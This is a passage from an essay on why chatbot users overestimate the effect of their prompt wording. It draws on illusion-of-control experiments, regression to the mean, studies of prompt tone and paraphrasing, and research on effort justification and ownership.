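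change in V(action) = 0.3 × 0.8 × (outcome − prediction)

change in V = 0.1 × 0.8 × (outcome − prediction)

Here V is the strength of an association, and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The numbers are the learning rates from the simulation. If both strengths start at zero, one success after the action raises the action's strength to 0.24 and the background's to 0.08. On trials without the action, only the background's strength changes. Successes on those trials raise it, so less of the success is attributed to the action, and after enough trials the action's strength falls close to zero. The fall took longest when both the action and success were frequent.

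Someone who acts every time never gets that correction. The strengths of the action and the background always change in a 3 to 1 ratio, so with a 70% success rate they hover around 0.525 and 0.175. The action keeps three quarters of the credit however long the learning continues. Real users may reason in more sophisticated ways, but reasoning cannot supply the missing comparison between acting and not acting.

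### Bad answers tend to be followed by better ones

Even if rewording does nothing, an answer that follows an unusually bad one will probably be better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If an answer is worse than 90% of the answers the model would give to the same prompt, regenerating it has a 90% chance of producing a better one.

Some requests are harder than others, so a bad answer is also a sign that the next answer to the same request may be bad. Suppose a user scores answers out of 100, with an average of 60. The average scores of different requests have a standard deviation of 10, and answers to the same request vary around its average with a standard deviation of 15. Differences between requests then account for 10²/(10² + 15²), or about 31%, of the variance. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed and one answer scores 30, which is 30 points below the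 overall average. If the user sends the same prompt again, the expected score is about 51, only 9 points below the average.

The same arithmetic applies to good answers. After a score of 90, another try would score about 69 on average. Users who retried good answers as often as bad ones would see many of them get worse, and might realise that the swings had little to do with their wording. But people who stop at a good answer see mostly improvements. Selective retry thus hides the evidence that would most easily correct the illusion. (The calculation fits regeneration and new conversations, but not corrections within the same conversation.)

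### People who act more often feel more in control

If coincidences between action and success drive the illusion of control, it should be stronger in people who act more often, and it should also affect people who only watch. An older theory, in which the illusion protects self-esteem, predicts that only those who act will have it.

Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2014) compared the two theories. In their second experiment, described in Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control*, participants saw the records of 100 fictional patients one at a time and could give each patient a drug. The drug was useless, since 80% of patients recovered with or without it. Half of the participants had seven doses for every ten patients, and the other half had three. Each participant had a partner who watched the same events on a second screen.

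Patients recovered 80% of the time with or without the drug, but participants with more doses rated it as more effective. So did the partners who watched them, and their illusion was just as strong. Among 100 patients, a participant with seven doses per ten patients would see about 56 recoveries after treatment and 24 without it. With three doses per ten, those numbers would be reversed, giving the participant more chances to see patients recover on their own.

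Because Yarritu and colleagues set the number of doses themselves, frequent use must have strengthened participants' belief in the drug. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* reports a correlation of 0.42 between how often people gave a similar drug and how much control they judged they had, but that could simply mean that people who believed in the drug used it more. Matute and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which belief and use strengthen each other. In another of their group's experiments, participants gave a useless drug less often if it had side effects, and then formed a weaker belief in it.

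In some classic experiments, depressed people judged how much control they had more accurately than others did. Matute and colleagues suggest that this is partly because depressed people act less often.

By analogy, people who often reword prompts should believe more strongly in the power of wording than people who rarely do. Little discourages rewording, since it takes a few seconds and has no obvious side effects. Someone who watches a colleague rework a prompt until it succeeds might come to the same belief. Frequently regenerating a response without changing the prompt should not have this effect, because each regeneration shows whether the same wording succeeds on another try. Users who always reword lack this evidence.

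In many of the experiments that Matute and colleagues review, the illusion of control was stronger when the desired outcome occurred by chance on 75% of trials than when it occurred on 25%. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants tried to switch on a light bulb, and those who saw it light up more often felt more in control, although they had no influence on it. So a better model could strengthen users' belief in useless prompting tricks, because more of them would be followed by a good answer. But users of better models also need fewer retries, which gives them fewer chances to form such beliefs.

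Instructions can help people judge their control more accurately. Participants who were trying to get as many successes as possible usually acted often and overestimated their control. Participants judged their control correctly when researchers asked them to test it and to act on about half of the trials. Most people who use a chatbot to finish a piece of work are like the first group, because they are trying to get a good result rather than test how much control they have.

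### Whether choosing is enough

Langer's lottery study suggested that merely choosing a ticket makes people think it is more likely to win. If so, choosing one's own words might make any prompt seem more promising. Klusowski, Small and Simmons expected to confirm Langer's idea when they tested it in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021).

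In the first seven experiments, people who chose their own lottery numbers or colours were no more confident than people who received them at random, and bet no more money. In the first experiment, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. The measures were sensitive enough to detect real control. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60% and participants knew which numbers were more likely to win, choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

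A small effect did appear when participants estimated the probability that their box held a prize. With three identical boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who chose their box and 32.1% among people who were assigned one. But most participants gave the correct probability, and the others' answers have a simpler explanation than a feeling of control. Someone who already thinks the middle box is lucky will choose it if they can, and will then say that their box is likely to win. If they are assigned a box at random, they will usually get a different one. In the last two experiments, some participants gave estimates before any box was selected, and a third and a quarter of them, respectively, already thought the boxes were unequal. Choosing did not make people's favourite box seem more likely to win.

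These experiments are much larger and better controlled than Langer's, and earlier work had already cast doubt on her result. A 2015 blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes Kühberger and colleagues (1995), who failed to reproduce the effect of choice in four experiments. Clark and Wohl find the evidence against an effect of choice convincing, but they object that Langer's theory was broader and was also meant to explain beliefs about lucky numbers. Klusowski and colleagues say they did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement.

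If people who write their own prompts trust the results more than people who use a template, the reason may be that they chose phrases they already believed in, so we should not assume that writing the prompt created unwarranted confidence. Such beliefs can still affect how users judge later results. *Beyond mediation* (2025), an online experiment with 150 psychology students, found that prior expectations changed judgments of control both directly and by changing how people acted. A user who has read that a certain phrase improves answers might include it in every prompt and so never learn how the model performs without it.

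The results on choice are compatible with those of the drug experiments. Participants in the lottery experiments made one choice and gave their ratings before they knew the result, so they had no coincidences between action and success to learn from. In the drug experiments, people saw dozens of outcomes. Retrying a prompt is more like the drug experiments, because the user acts, sees an answer and acts again.

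### When people do have control

In most experiments on the illusion of control, participants have no control, so any error must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argued that this design had misled the field and that people are simply bad at estimating control. In their three studies, people who had a great deal of control underestimated it. According to Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, people overestimated their control when it was low, underestimated it when it was high but incomplete, and were accurate when it was total.

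Uncertainty alone could cause both errors. For example, someone who doesn't trust their own observations might estimate their control as halfway between the true figure and 50%. They would then estimate 25% when they have no control, which looks like an illusion of power, and 65% when they have 80% control, which looks like modesty.

There is reason to be cautious about the paper's data. Harvard Business School concluded in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies this. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, Moore says that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. He says he never had the raw data for any of the three studies and is not sure whether the data needed to reproduce the results are available. Sharek provided no information. However, Moore reported in April 2024 that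 a direct replication of the second study had largely reproduced the original results.

That replication is a good reason to take the second study seriously. The other two deserve little weight until someone repeats them. The argument about zero control doesn't depend on any of the data, because nobody can underestimate zero control on a scale that starts at zero.

Clark and Wohl note that skill gives players some real control in poker, blackjack and sports betting, but that people who prefer these games still tend to overestimate how skilled they are.

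### What to expect when skill and chance are mixed

Prompting involves both skill and chance, since supplying a missing file can make success much more likely but swapping a word for its synonym may change nothing. The best-supported version of the illusion comes from the drug experiments, which found that people who often do something before a frequent success overestimate the effect of what they did. How much users overestimate the effect of changing a prompt should then depend on how much the change really helps.

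In these invented examples, a user always changes the prompt after a failure, and 60% of the new attempts succeed. The user assumes the old prompt would have kept failing.

| Change to the prompt | Success if left unchanged | Success after the change | Real effect | Effect the user infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping synonyms | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60 points |
| Clearer instructions | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 60 points |
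| Supplying a missing file | 5% | 60% | 55 points | 60 points |

Both changes feel equally successful to the user, who is almost right about the file and completely wrong about the synonyms. Users could also underestimate how much their prompts matter. Even after they supply the file, 40% of attempts fail, and someone who sees two failures in a row may decide that the model is too random for prompts to make a difference. If Gino and colleagues are right, this underestimate should be most common for changes that help a lot.

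Retrying also gives users some real control. In the earlier example, trying up to five times raised the chance of getting a good answer from 30% to 83%, so a user who feels that they can usually get one eventually is right. The mistake is to credit the wording of the final prompt instead of persistence, and then to expect that wording to work on the first try in the next task.

Users could check whether rewording helps by tossing a coin after each failure to decide whether to reword the prompt or regenerate. For a large effect, such as that of the missing file, a dozen or so retries of each kind would usually be enough. But Faghih and colleagues usually found effects of five points or less for paraphrasing, and a user would need more than 1,500 retries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Hardly anyone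 will do that for a single phrase, so users can't learn from personal experience whether most small changes in wording help.

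## How much the wording of a prompt matters, and who gets the credit or blame

A single user can rarely tell whether a small change in wording helps, but researchers can, by running the same prompts hundreds of times. Their experiments show that users, unlike lottery players, have some control over the results, though how much depends on what they change. Describing a task more fully can help a good deal, while a polite or threatening tone may help with one question or model and hurt with another. Users' opinion of a model's ability also depends on whether they credit the prompt or the model for a result.

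### How much of a gain comes from the prompt

The most careful measurement of users' control comes from images, not text. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. The experiment ran in December 2023. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of a $4 fee. The generator kept no memory of earlier attempts, and participants knew this. The researchers assigned people at random to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which they had. (A third group used DALL-E 3 with automatic changes to their prompts.)

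A program scored how closely each image resembled the target, with 1 for a perfect match. Since the same prompt can produce different images, the researchers generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

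Jahani and colleagues ran every prompt from both groups on both models to separate the model's contribution from that of the prompts. This table gives the average score of each combination, relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Score on DALL-E 2 | Score on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Moving the old prompts to the new model raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to users adapting their prompts to what the new model could do.

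The estimate that prompts account for half is rough. The p-value for their contribution was 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. If the model's contribution is held at 0.0084, the prompts' share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly two thirds.

The split also depends on which change comes first. Suppose we start with DALL-E 2 and its users' prompts, but switch to the DALL-E 3 users' prompts before upgrading the model. The new prompts then add only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the upgrade adds the other 88%. The more detailed prompts were of little use to a model that could not follow them. So there may be no correct answer to whether a good result was due to the user or the model, since the prompts and the model each made the other more useful.

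Users' prompts matter less on some tasks. The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds a 2025 experiment in which people designed a logo for an invented organisation. Adapted prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain from the better model. Fixing a bug or matching a required format seems closer to reproducing a picture than to designing a logo, so the larger figure from the picture experiment may be the better guide for those tasks. However, neither experiment tested text.

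Prompts can still matter in creative work. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality but only 4% of the variation in the quantity of output. Differences between repeated answers to the same prompt explained 11% and 34%, respectively. The study measured how much answers varied, not how much users gain by adapting to a new model.

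Jahani and colleagues also report that participants improved with practice. Part of their evidence, a comparison of each person's first attempt with their best, is weak because the best of ten attempts will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything. But average scores also rose from attempt to attempt, which picking the best attempt cannot explain. However, people who said they rarely used generative AI did better on average than frequent users, and people with a more positive view of it did worse.

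### What people do after a lucky result

Jahani and colleagues generated at least ten more images for each prompt, so they could also study luck. They knew when the image a participant saw was better than the prompt usually produced, which the participant had no way of knowing.

After a lucky image, people stayed closer to the prompt that had produced it, and more often added to it without removing anything. Their next prompt was about 0.3 words longer for each standard deviation of luck. They scored higher on the next attempt than people who had just had an unlucky image, but there was no significant steady relationship between luck and the next score. Luck on the first attempt had no lasting effect on prompt length and no reliable effect on later performance. One comparison of later performance was barely significant (p = 0.048) before any correction for the number of tests, and the others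 were not.

People therefore treated luck as evidence about their wording, much as research on illusory control would predict. This may not have been a mistake, because a good image is some evidence of a good prompt. Even a perfectly rational user who could not see the other images would have built on the lucky prompts more often. Jahani and colleagues suggest that participants may have given random variation too much weight, but their test cannot distinguish a sensible response from an excessive one.

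The test also measured behaviour, not belief. Someone might keep a prompt because they think the wording is clever, because they think the model is good at this kind of picture, or because they don't feel like typing a new one. An extra third of a word is also weak evidence of strong conviction.

### Why a trick can work once and fail later

In the text experiments, researchers usually keep the request the same and change only its tone or phrasing. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 198 PhD-level science questions. They ran each question 100 times with the opening "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question".

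On some questions, the opening greatly changed how often GPT-4o answered correctly. One version led by 61 percentage points on one question, and the other led by 63 points on another. With 100 runs of each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 25 points. But across all the questions, the differences mostly cancelled out. GPT-4o passed about the same number of questions with either opening, whether passing meant being right every time, 90% of the time or most of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the only significant difference was 6.6 points in favour of "please", under the loosest of these standards.

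Removing an instruction about how to format the answer had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues did this, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o-mini fell by 12.1 percentage points.

Suppose that, on a particular question, a prompt opening with "please" succeeds 80% of the time and one opening with "I order you" succeeds 20% of the time. If a user tries each once, there is a 64% chance that only the polite version succeeds and a 4% chance that only the commanding one does. The user will probably conclude that politeness works, though it may not help on other questions.

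Repeating the test on the same question, as someone does when they keep retrying a request that fails, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a phrase has no effect on average but typically raises or lowers the success rate by 20 points, depending on the question, around an average of 50%. If a user runs the prompt 100 times with the phrase and 100 times without it on one question, their estimate of the phrase's average effect will have a standard error of about 21 points. If they run each version once on 100 different questions, the standard error is about 7 points.

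Published tests can mislead in the same way. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) retested their earlier finding that GPT-4o did better when users were rude. In the earlier test of 50 questions, very rude prompts scored 84.8% and very polite ones 80.8%, a gap of two questions. When they reran those questions ten times each in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%. They then tried seven tones on 570 questions from a wider range of subjects.

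| Model | Neutral prompt | Best tone | Worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | Polite, 73.0% | Flattering, 60.5% |

Threats worked best on one model and worst on two others, so a user who learns to use threats on Gemini 2.5 Flash and moves to GPT-5-nano would lose about 11 points. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also found effects that varied by model and language. Polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11%, but not in every case.

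Tone may sometimes change how strict a model is without making it better at the task. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested models that rated the relevance of search results. One lenient model became stricter when prompts were very polite or very rude. It then agreed more with the strict reference ratings, but the same change could have lowered its agreement with more lenient ones. This might explain why studies disagree about the effect of rudeness, although the evidence for it is observational.

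### Why rewording helps even if the new wording is no better

Swapping synonyms has roughly no effect when averaged over many questions, as the previous section assumed, but rewording a question can be a better way to retry than that average suggests. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings of the same question, using four models, three sets of questions, seven wordings of each question and five answers per wording.

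In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it word for word did. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

If a model handles some wordings of a question better than others, a failure is evidence that the current wording is a bad one. Suppose half of all wordings succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which are which. Pressing "regenerate" after a failure then succeeds only 18% of the time, as in the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, while a new wording picked at random succeeds 50% of the time.

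This user is right that rewording helped and probably right that the new wording suits this question better. But they haven't learned how to phrase prompts in general, because they picked the new words at random and different ones may work better for the next question.

The measured benefit of rewording is much smaller than in this example. Over five attempts, using five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Users who reword each retry are therefore slightly more likely to get a good answer, but they will also get less consistent results.

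A single wording can also give the wrong impression of a model. In the main part of their study, which covered more than 20 models, Faghih and colleagues compared each question's original wording with several paraphrases. For the median model, the original wording gave the opposite result from most of the paraphrases on about 15% of the misconception questions. A user who tried only the original wording of one of those questions would think the model could answer it when it usually couldn't, or the other way round.

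### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Few tests of wording cover the latest models, but Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) included two leading models from 2025 in *Brittlebench*. They changed multiple-choice questions in various ways that kept the meaning intact, and recorded how far accuracy fell with the worst change of each type. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 5.66 for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. Adding things like personas and emotional phrases lowered it by 1.56 and 4.75 points, respectively. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes lowered it more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points.

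These figures overstate the effect of a typical change, because each is for the worst variant. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so some of the drop may be random. Still, correcting typos seems a better use of a user's time than searching for a polite or emotional phrase, at least with these two models.

Longer reasoning does not always make models more consistent across different wordings of a question. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, average accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 3 points, and the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

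### Finding a magic phrase by search

A prompt can also work well for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one language model write instructions that were deliberately irrelevant to a task. The instructions could set a tone, a ritual or a persona, but a filter rejected any that mentioned the subject or advised on how to solve the problem. A prompt for mathematics could not contain words like "number" or "calculate".

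The researchers began with 24 irrelevant prompts and tested them on sample questions. They kept the five best, produced 24 variations of them, and repeated this step twice. They then chose a winner using a second set of questions and measured its accuracy on a third.

Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks with the winning irrelevant prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompting method and 68.0% with a program that tuned relevant prompts to each task. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a percentage point of the best alternative. Some of the benefit may come from the form of the instructions. On one benchmark, gibberish that kept only a minimal instruction about how to present the answer did about as well as readable irrelevant prompts.

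The best prompts the search found for one benchmark rarely worked well on others. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on school mathematics problems with prompts found using those problems, but only 14% with prompts found using medical questions. The search did find some prompts that worked across all seven benchmarks when it used questions from all of them. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well such prompts would work on the leading commercial models.

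Users who try one phrase after another are running a small search of their own. They stop when a phrase is followed by a good answer, and it is natural to credit the phrase's meaning. But in the experiment, a prompt's success had little to do with its meaning, and a plausible phrase could work because of some equally obscure quirk of the model.

Users also lack the separate questions that the researchers used to check their highest-scoring prompts. Suppose someone tests 96 useless prompts on 50 questions each, with a 50% chance of success on every question. The top scorer will get about 67% by luck alone. It would get about 50% on new questions, but a user who has finished the job has little reason to test it again.

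### Who gets the blame when an answer is bad

People have conflicting theories about how to write prompts, as one would expect from such noisy evidence. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out, then interviewed them. Almost all the students had a strategy for writing prompts, but their strategies often conflicted. Some gave as much detail as possible because they thought it would produce a more detailed answer, while others kept their prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones.

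Most participants had learned their strategies by trial and error, and some from friends or social media. Nobody mentioned using guidance from the company that made the assistant. One participant had learned online to tell ChatGPT to assume it was an expert. That advice may be outdated, since Meincke says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that such personas matter "less today".

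When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. If identical prompts always led to identical answers, regenerating would be pointless, and any improvement after rewording a prompt would have to come from the new wording. A user who believed this could blame every failure on the prompt, even if they were not especially modest.

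The interviews are suggestive at best. All 20 participants were students at one university, and 17 were women. Seymour and colleagues don't say how many blamed themselves. The participants used a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4, which is now old.

Such explanations can change a user's opinion of a model even if they remember every result. Blaming the prompt for a failure protects the model's reputation, while blaming the model lowers it. Crediting the prompt for a success also keeps the opinion of the model lower than it would be if the model got the credit. As a simple illustration, suppose a user ignores any result that they put down to the prompt and judges the model on the rest. If p is the true success rate, b the share of failures they blame on the prompt and c the share of successes they credit to it, then

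apparent success rate = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

For a model that succeeds half the time, this gives:

| Failures blamed on the prompt | Successes credited to the prompt | Apparent success rate of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| Half | None | 67% |
| None | Half | 33% |
| Half | Half | 50% |
| Three quarters | A quarter | 75% |

Users overrate the model if they blame the prompt for failures more readily than they credit it for successes, and underrate it if they do the opposite. If they do both equally, the errors cancel out. But a user who attributes almost every result to the prompt learns very little about the model, however many times they retry, so their opinion of it would depend mostly on what they already believed or on what other people say.

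Users are sometimes right to blame themselves for a failure. If a user forgot to attach a file, the failure is little evidence of how the model performs when it has the file. Self-blame is harder to justify when the prompt was clear and a paraphrase would have worked, because the user could not have known which wording would succeed, and a more reliable model would have answered both. Faghih and colleagues therefore treat success across different wordings as part of a model's capability.

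A user who rightly blames their own vague prompts for some of a model's failures can still be wrong about how well it will work for them. If vague prompts cause half of the failures, and the user will write equally vague prompts tomorrow, they should expect the same number of failures. Leaving out the failures caused by vague prompts is fairer to the model, but it leads the user to expect too few failures in their own use.

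Sometimes a poor result comes from a step between the user and the model that produces it. In the third group of the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, and the participants did not know. The rewriting often added details that the target picture lacked, and it removed 58% of the gain from the better model. Participants in this group would have been wrong to blame their own wording or to conclude that DALL-E 3 was bad at following instructions.

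No study seems to have measured directly how users divide credit and blame between their prompts and the model, or how this changes their opinion of the model. Researchers could extend Jahani and colleagues' method to measure both. After each attempt, participants would say how much of the result was due to their wording, and at the end they would estimate how often the model succeeds on a first attempt. The researchers could then rerun every prompt to see which results were due to wording and which to luck.

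## Whether effort spent on prompting raises the opinion of the model

People tend to value things more if they worked or suffered for them, which psychologists call effort justification. If this applies to prompting, a user who spent a long, frustrating session rewriting a prompt six times could end up with a better opinion of the model than someone who got the same answer on the first try. But needing six tries is also a sign of a weak model, so the session could just as well lower the user's opinion. The evidence on both sides is indirect and comes mostly from studies of groups, furniture and short stories.

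### The initiation experiment

Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, recruited 63 college women for group discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned them to three conditions. Women in the severe condition first read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Women in the mild condition read five tamer words, such as "virgin" and "petting", and the control group read nothing. The experimenter described the reading as a test to identify people who would be too embarrassed to talk, and said that nobody had to take it.

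All the women then listened to what they thought was a live discussion by their new group. It was really a recording about sexual behaviour in animals, and Aronson and Mills had made it as boring as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

| Initiation | Discussion (out of 135) | Group members (out of 120) | Total (out of 255) |
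|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 97.6 | 97.7 | 195.3 |
| Mild | 81.8 | 89.3 | 171.1 |
| None | 80.2 | 89.9 | 166.7 |

(The control group's first two scores add up to 170.1, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, but the pattern is the same either way.)

The severe group's total was about 0.7 standard deviations above the mild group's. The mild test made almost no difference, and Aronson and Mills thought this was because it was too painless to count as an investment. If they are right, pressing "regenerate" twice shouldn't change a user's opinion of the model, but spending an evening rewriting prompts might.

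Their explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs clash. A woman who had embarrassed herself to join a group and then found it dull could feel better by deciding that the embarrassment had been slight or that the group was interesting. After the severe test, it was easier to believe that the group was interesting.

### Other explanations

The explicit passages might also have excited the women, or any discussion might have seemed pleasant after such an ordeal. Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out several explanations like these in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). They replaced the reading with electric shocks, which some participants received as a test for joining the group and others as part of a supposedly unrelated experiment. Severe shocks led to higher ratings of a dull discussion only when they were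 part of the test for joining. Sexual excitement can't explain this, and neither can contrast with the pain, because both groups had felt the same pain before they listened.

Contrast may matter more than effort in prompting. A mediocre sixth answer can look good after five terrible ones, even to someone who only watched. But the terrible answers came from the same model, so contrast gives the user no obvious reason to think better of the model.

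People also overvalue things they have made. In *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), people assembled storage boxes, folded origami and built Lego sets. They valued their amateurish creations about as highly as experts' creations, and expected other people to agree. The effect faded if they destroyed what they had built or failed to finish it. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) found the effect again and attributed it to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) lists pride in completing a task as another possible cause, and describes a later study that cast doubt on whether ownership matters much.

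These explanations lead to different predictions about prompting. If dissonance is the cause, effort should raise a user's opinion of the model most when the final answer is disappointing, because a good answer already justifies the effort. If pride is the cause, effort should raise that opinion only when the session ends in success, so a user who gives up after six tries should think no better of the model.

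### How well the theory has held up

Dissonance theory now looks less secure than textbooks suggest. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) discuss a replication that they and others ran in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students in most of the laboratories wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most of them opposed. The researchers told some students to write the essay and gave others a choice. Dissonance theory predicts that students with a choice will change their minds more, because the others can tell themselves they were only following instructions.

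The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Both were less opposed to the increase than students who had written about a neutral topic. This fits the theory, but people can also persuade themselves of a view by thinking up arguments for it. The replication analysed more than 1,200 people, while the 1983 experiment it was modelled on had only ten per condition. Critics objected that students in the group without a choice still felt moderately free, which could have hidden the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that researchers in nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings of freedom in that condition and still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

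Effort justification relies on the same reasoning about choice. People who freely go through an ordeal have no outside excuse for it, so they supposedly justify it by valuing the result more. If free choice makes no difference to dissonance, this explanation is doubtful. But nobody in the 39 laboratories had to work or suffer to get something, so the replication did not test whether effort makes people like the result more. Effort could still have that effect for another reason, such as pride.

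Direct tests of effort justification are few and mostly small. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the initiation experiment with 70 people and rewarded about half of them for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward. Dissonance theory predicts some dependence of this kind, since a reward gives people another reason for going through with the initiation.

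Real initiations offer less support. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared new members of two Dutch student organisations. One sent them to a campsite for a week of hard labour with little food or sleep, then held evenings at which senior members bullied and embarrassed them. The other had a shorter and gentler initiation. The harsher treatment did not make new members like their group more. Members' ratings of severity had almost no correlation with liking (between −0.04 and −0.13), and those in a worse mood liked the group less. This was not a randomised experiment, and the two organisations also differed in size, politics and whether they admitted men. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that suffering for something reliably makes people like it more.

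Replications of related effects have had mixed results. The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge a thing's quality by how much work went into it. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, a 2023 replication supported one of the two experiments it repeated but did not clearly support the other. *Impact of ownership on liking and value* reports that one difference between owners and non-owners was about as large as in the original study, but the difference between sellers' and buyers' prices was 0.10 standard deviations or less, compared with 0.99 in the original. The IKEA effect seems to have better support, but it concerns things people feel they have made, and many users may not feel that way about a chatbot's answer.

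### Effort and ownership in work with AI

Several experiments have tested when people feel that AI-assisted work is their own. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to think of new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras and speakers. One group worked alone, and four other groups each used GPT-4.1 in a different way. Specialists from a carmaker's innovation department then rated the ideas without any input from the participants.

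| How people worked | Mental workload (0–100) | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Experts' quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asked them questions | 60 | 5.71 | 2.96 |
| The model made suggestions | 58 | 5.24 | 2.78 |
| The model rewrote their idea | 41 | 5.03 | 3.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 50 | 4.99 | 2.70 |
| No AI | 57 | 6.11 | 2.68 |

People who answered the model's questions worked harder than those whose idea the model rewrote, and felt 0.57 standard deviations more ownership of the idea. People who received suggestions worked almost as hard as those who answered questions, but didn't feel significantly more ownership than those whose idea the model rewrote. Across all participants, workload explained only 3% of the variation in ownership. Ownership seems to depend more on how much of the idea came from the person than on how hard they worked. Feeling ownership of an idea also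 doesn't mean the idea is good, since people who worked alone felt the most ownership and the experts rated their ideas lowest.

Maier and colleagues then ran a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students. In a new condition, people twice chose among the model's suggestions and could then edit the result, which is fairly close to picking the best of several regenerated answers. Sense of ownership in the question condition was 0.49 standard deviations higher than with a single rewrite and 1.33 higher than with repeated choosing. So people seem to have felt less ownership after choosing repeatedly than after accepting one rewrite. This is a reason to doubt that regeneration, which involves even less writing, makes users attached to the answer.

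In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel made people do pointless work, somewhat like an initiation. In their first experiment, 29 people wrote prompts for short stories and submitted them in three ways: with an ordinary button, with a button they had to hold down for up to a minute, and with a slider they had to move up and down as many as 225 times. Longer prompts needed less holding or sliding, and a prompt of 150 words needed none.

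| How people submitted the prompt | Median length of prompt | Median effort (0–100) | Median ownership (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 words | 4 | 28 |
| Holding the button | 35 words | 20 | 41 |
| Moving the slider | 49 words | 20 | 48 |

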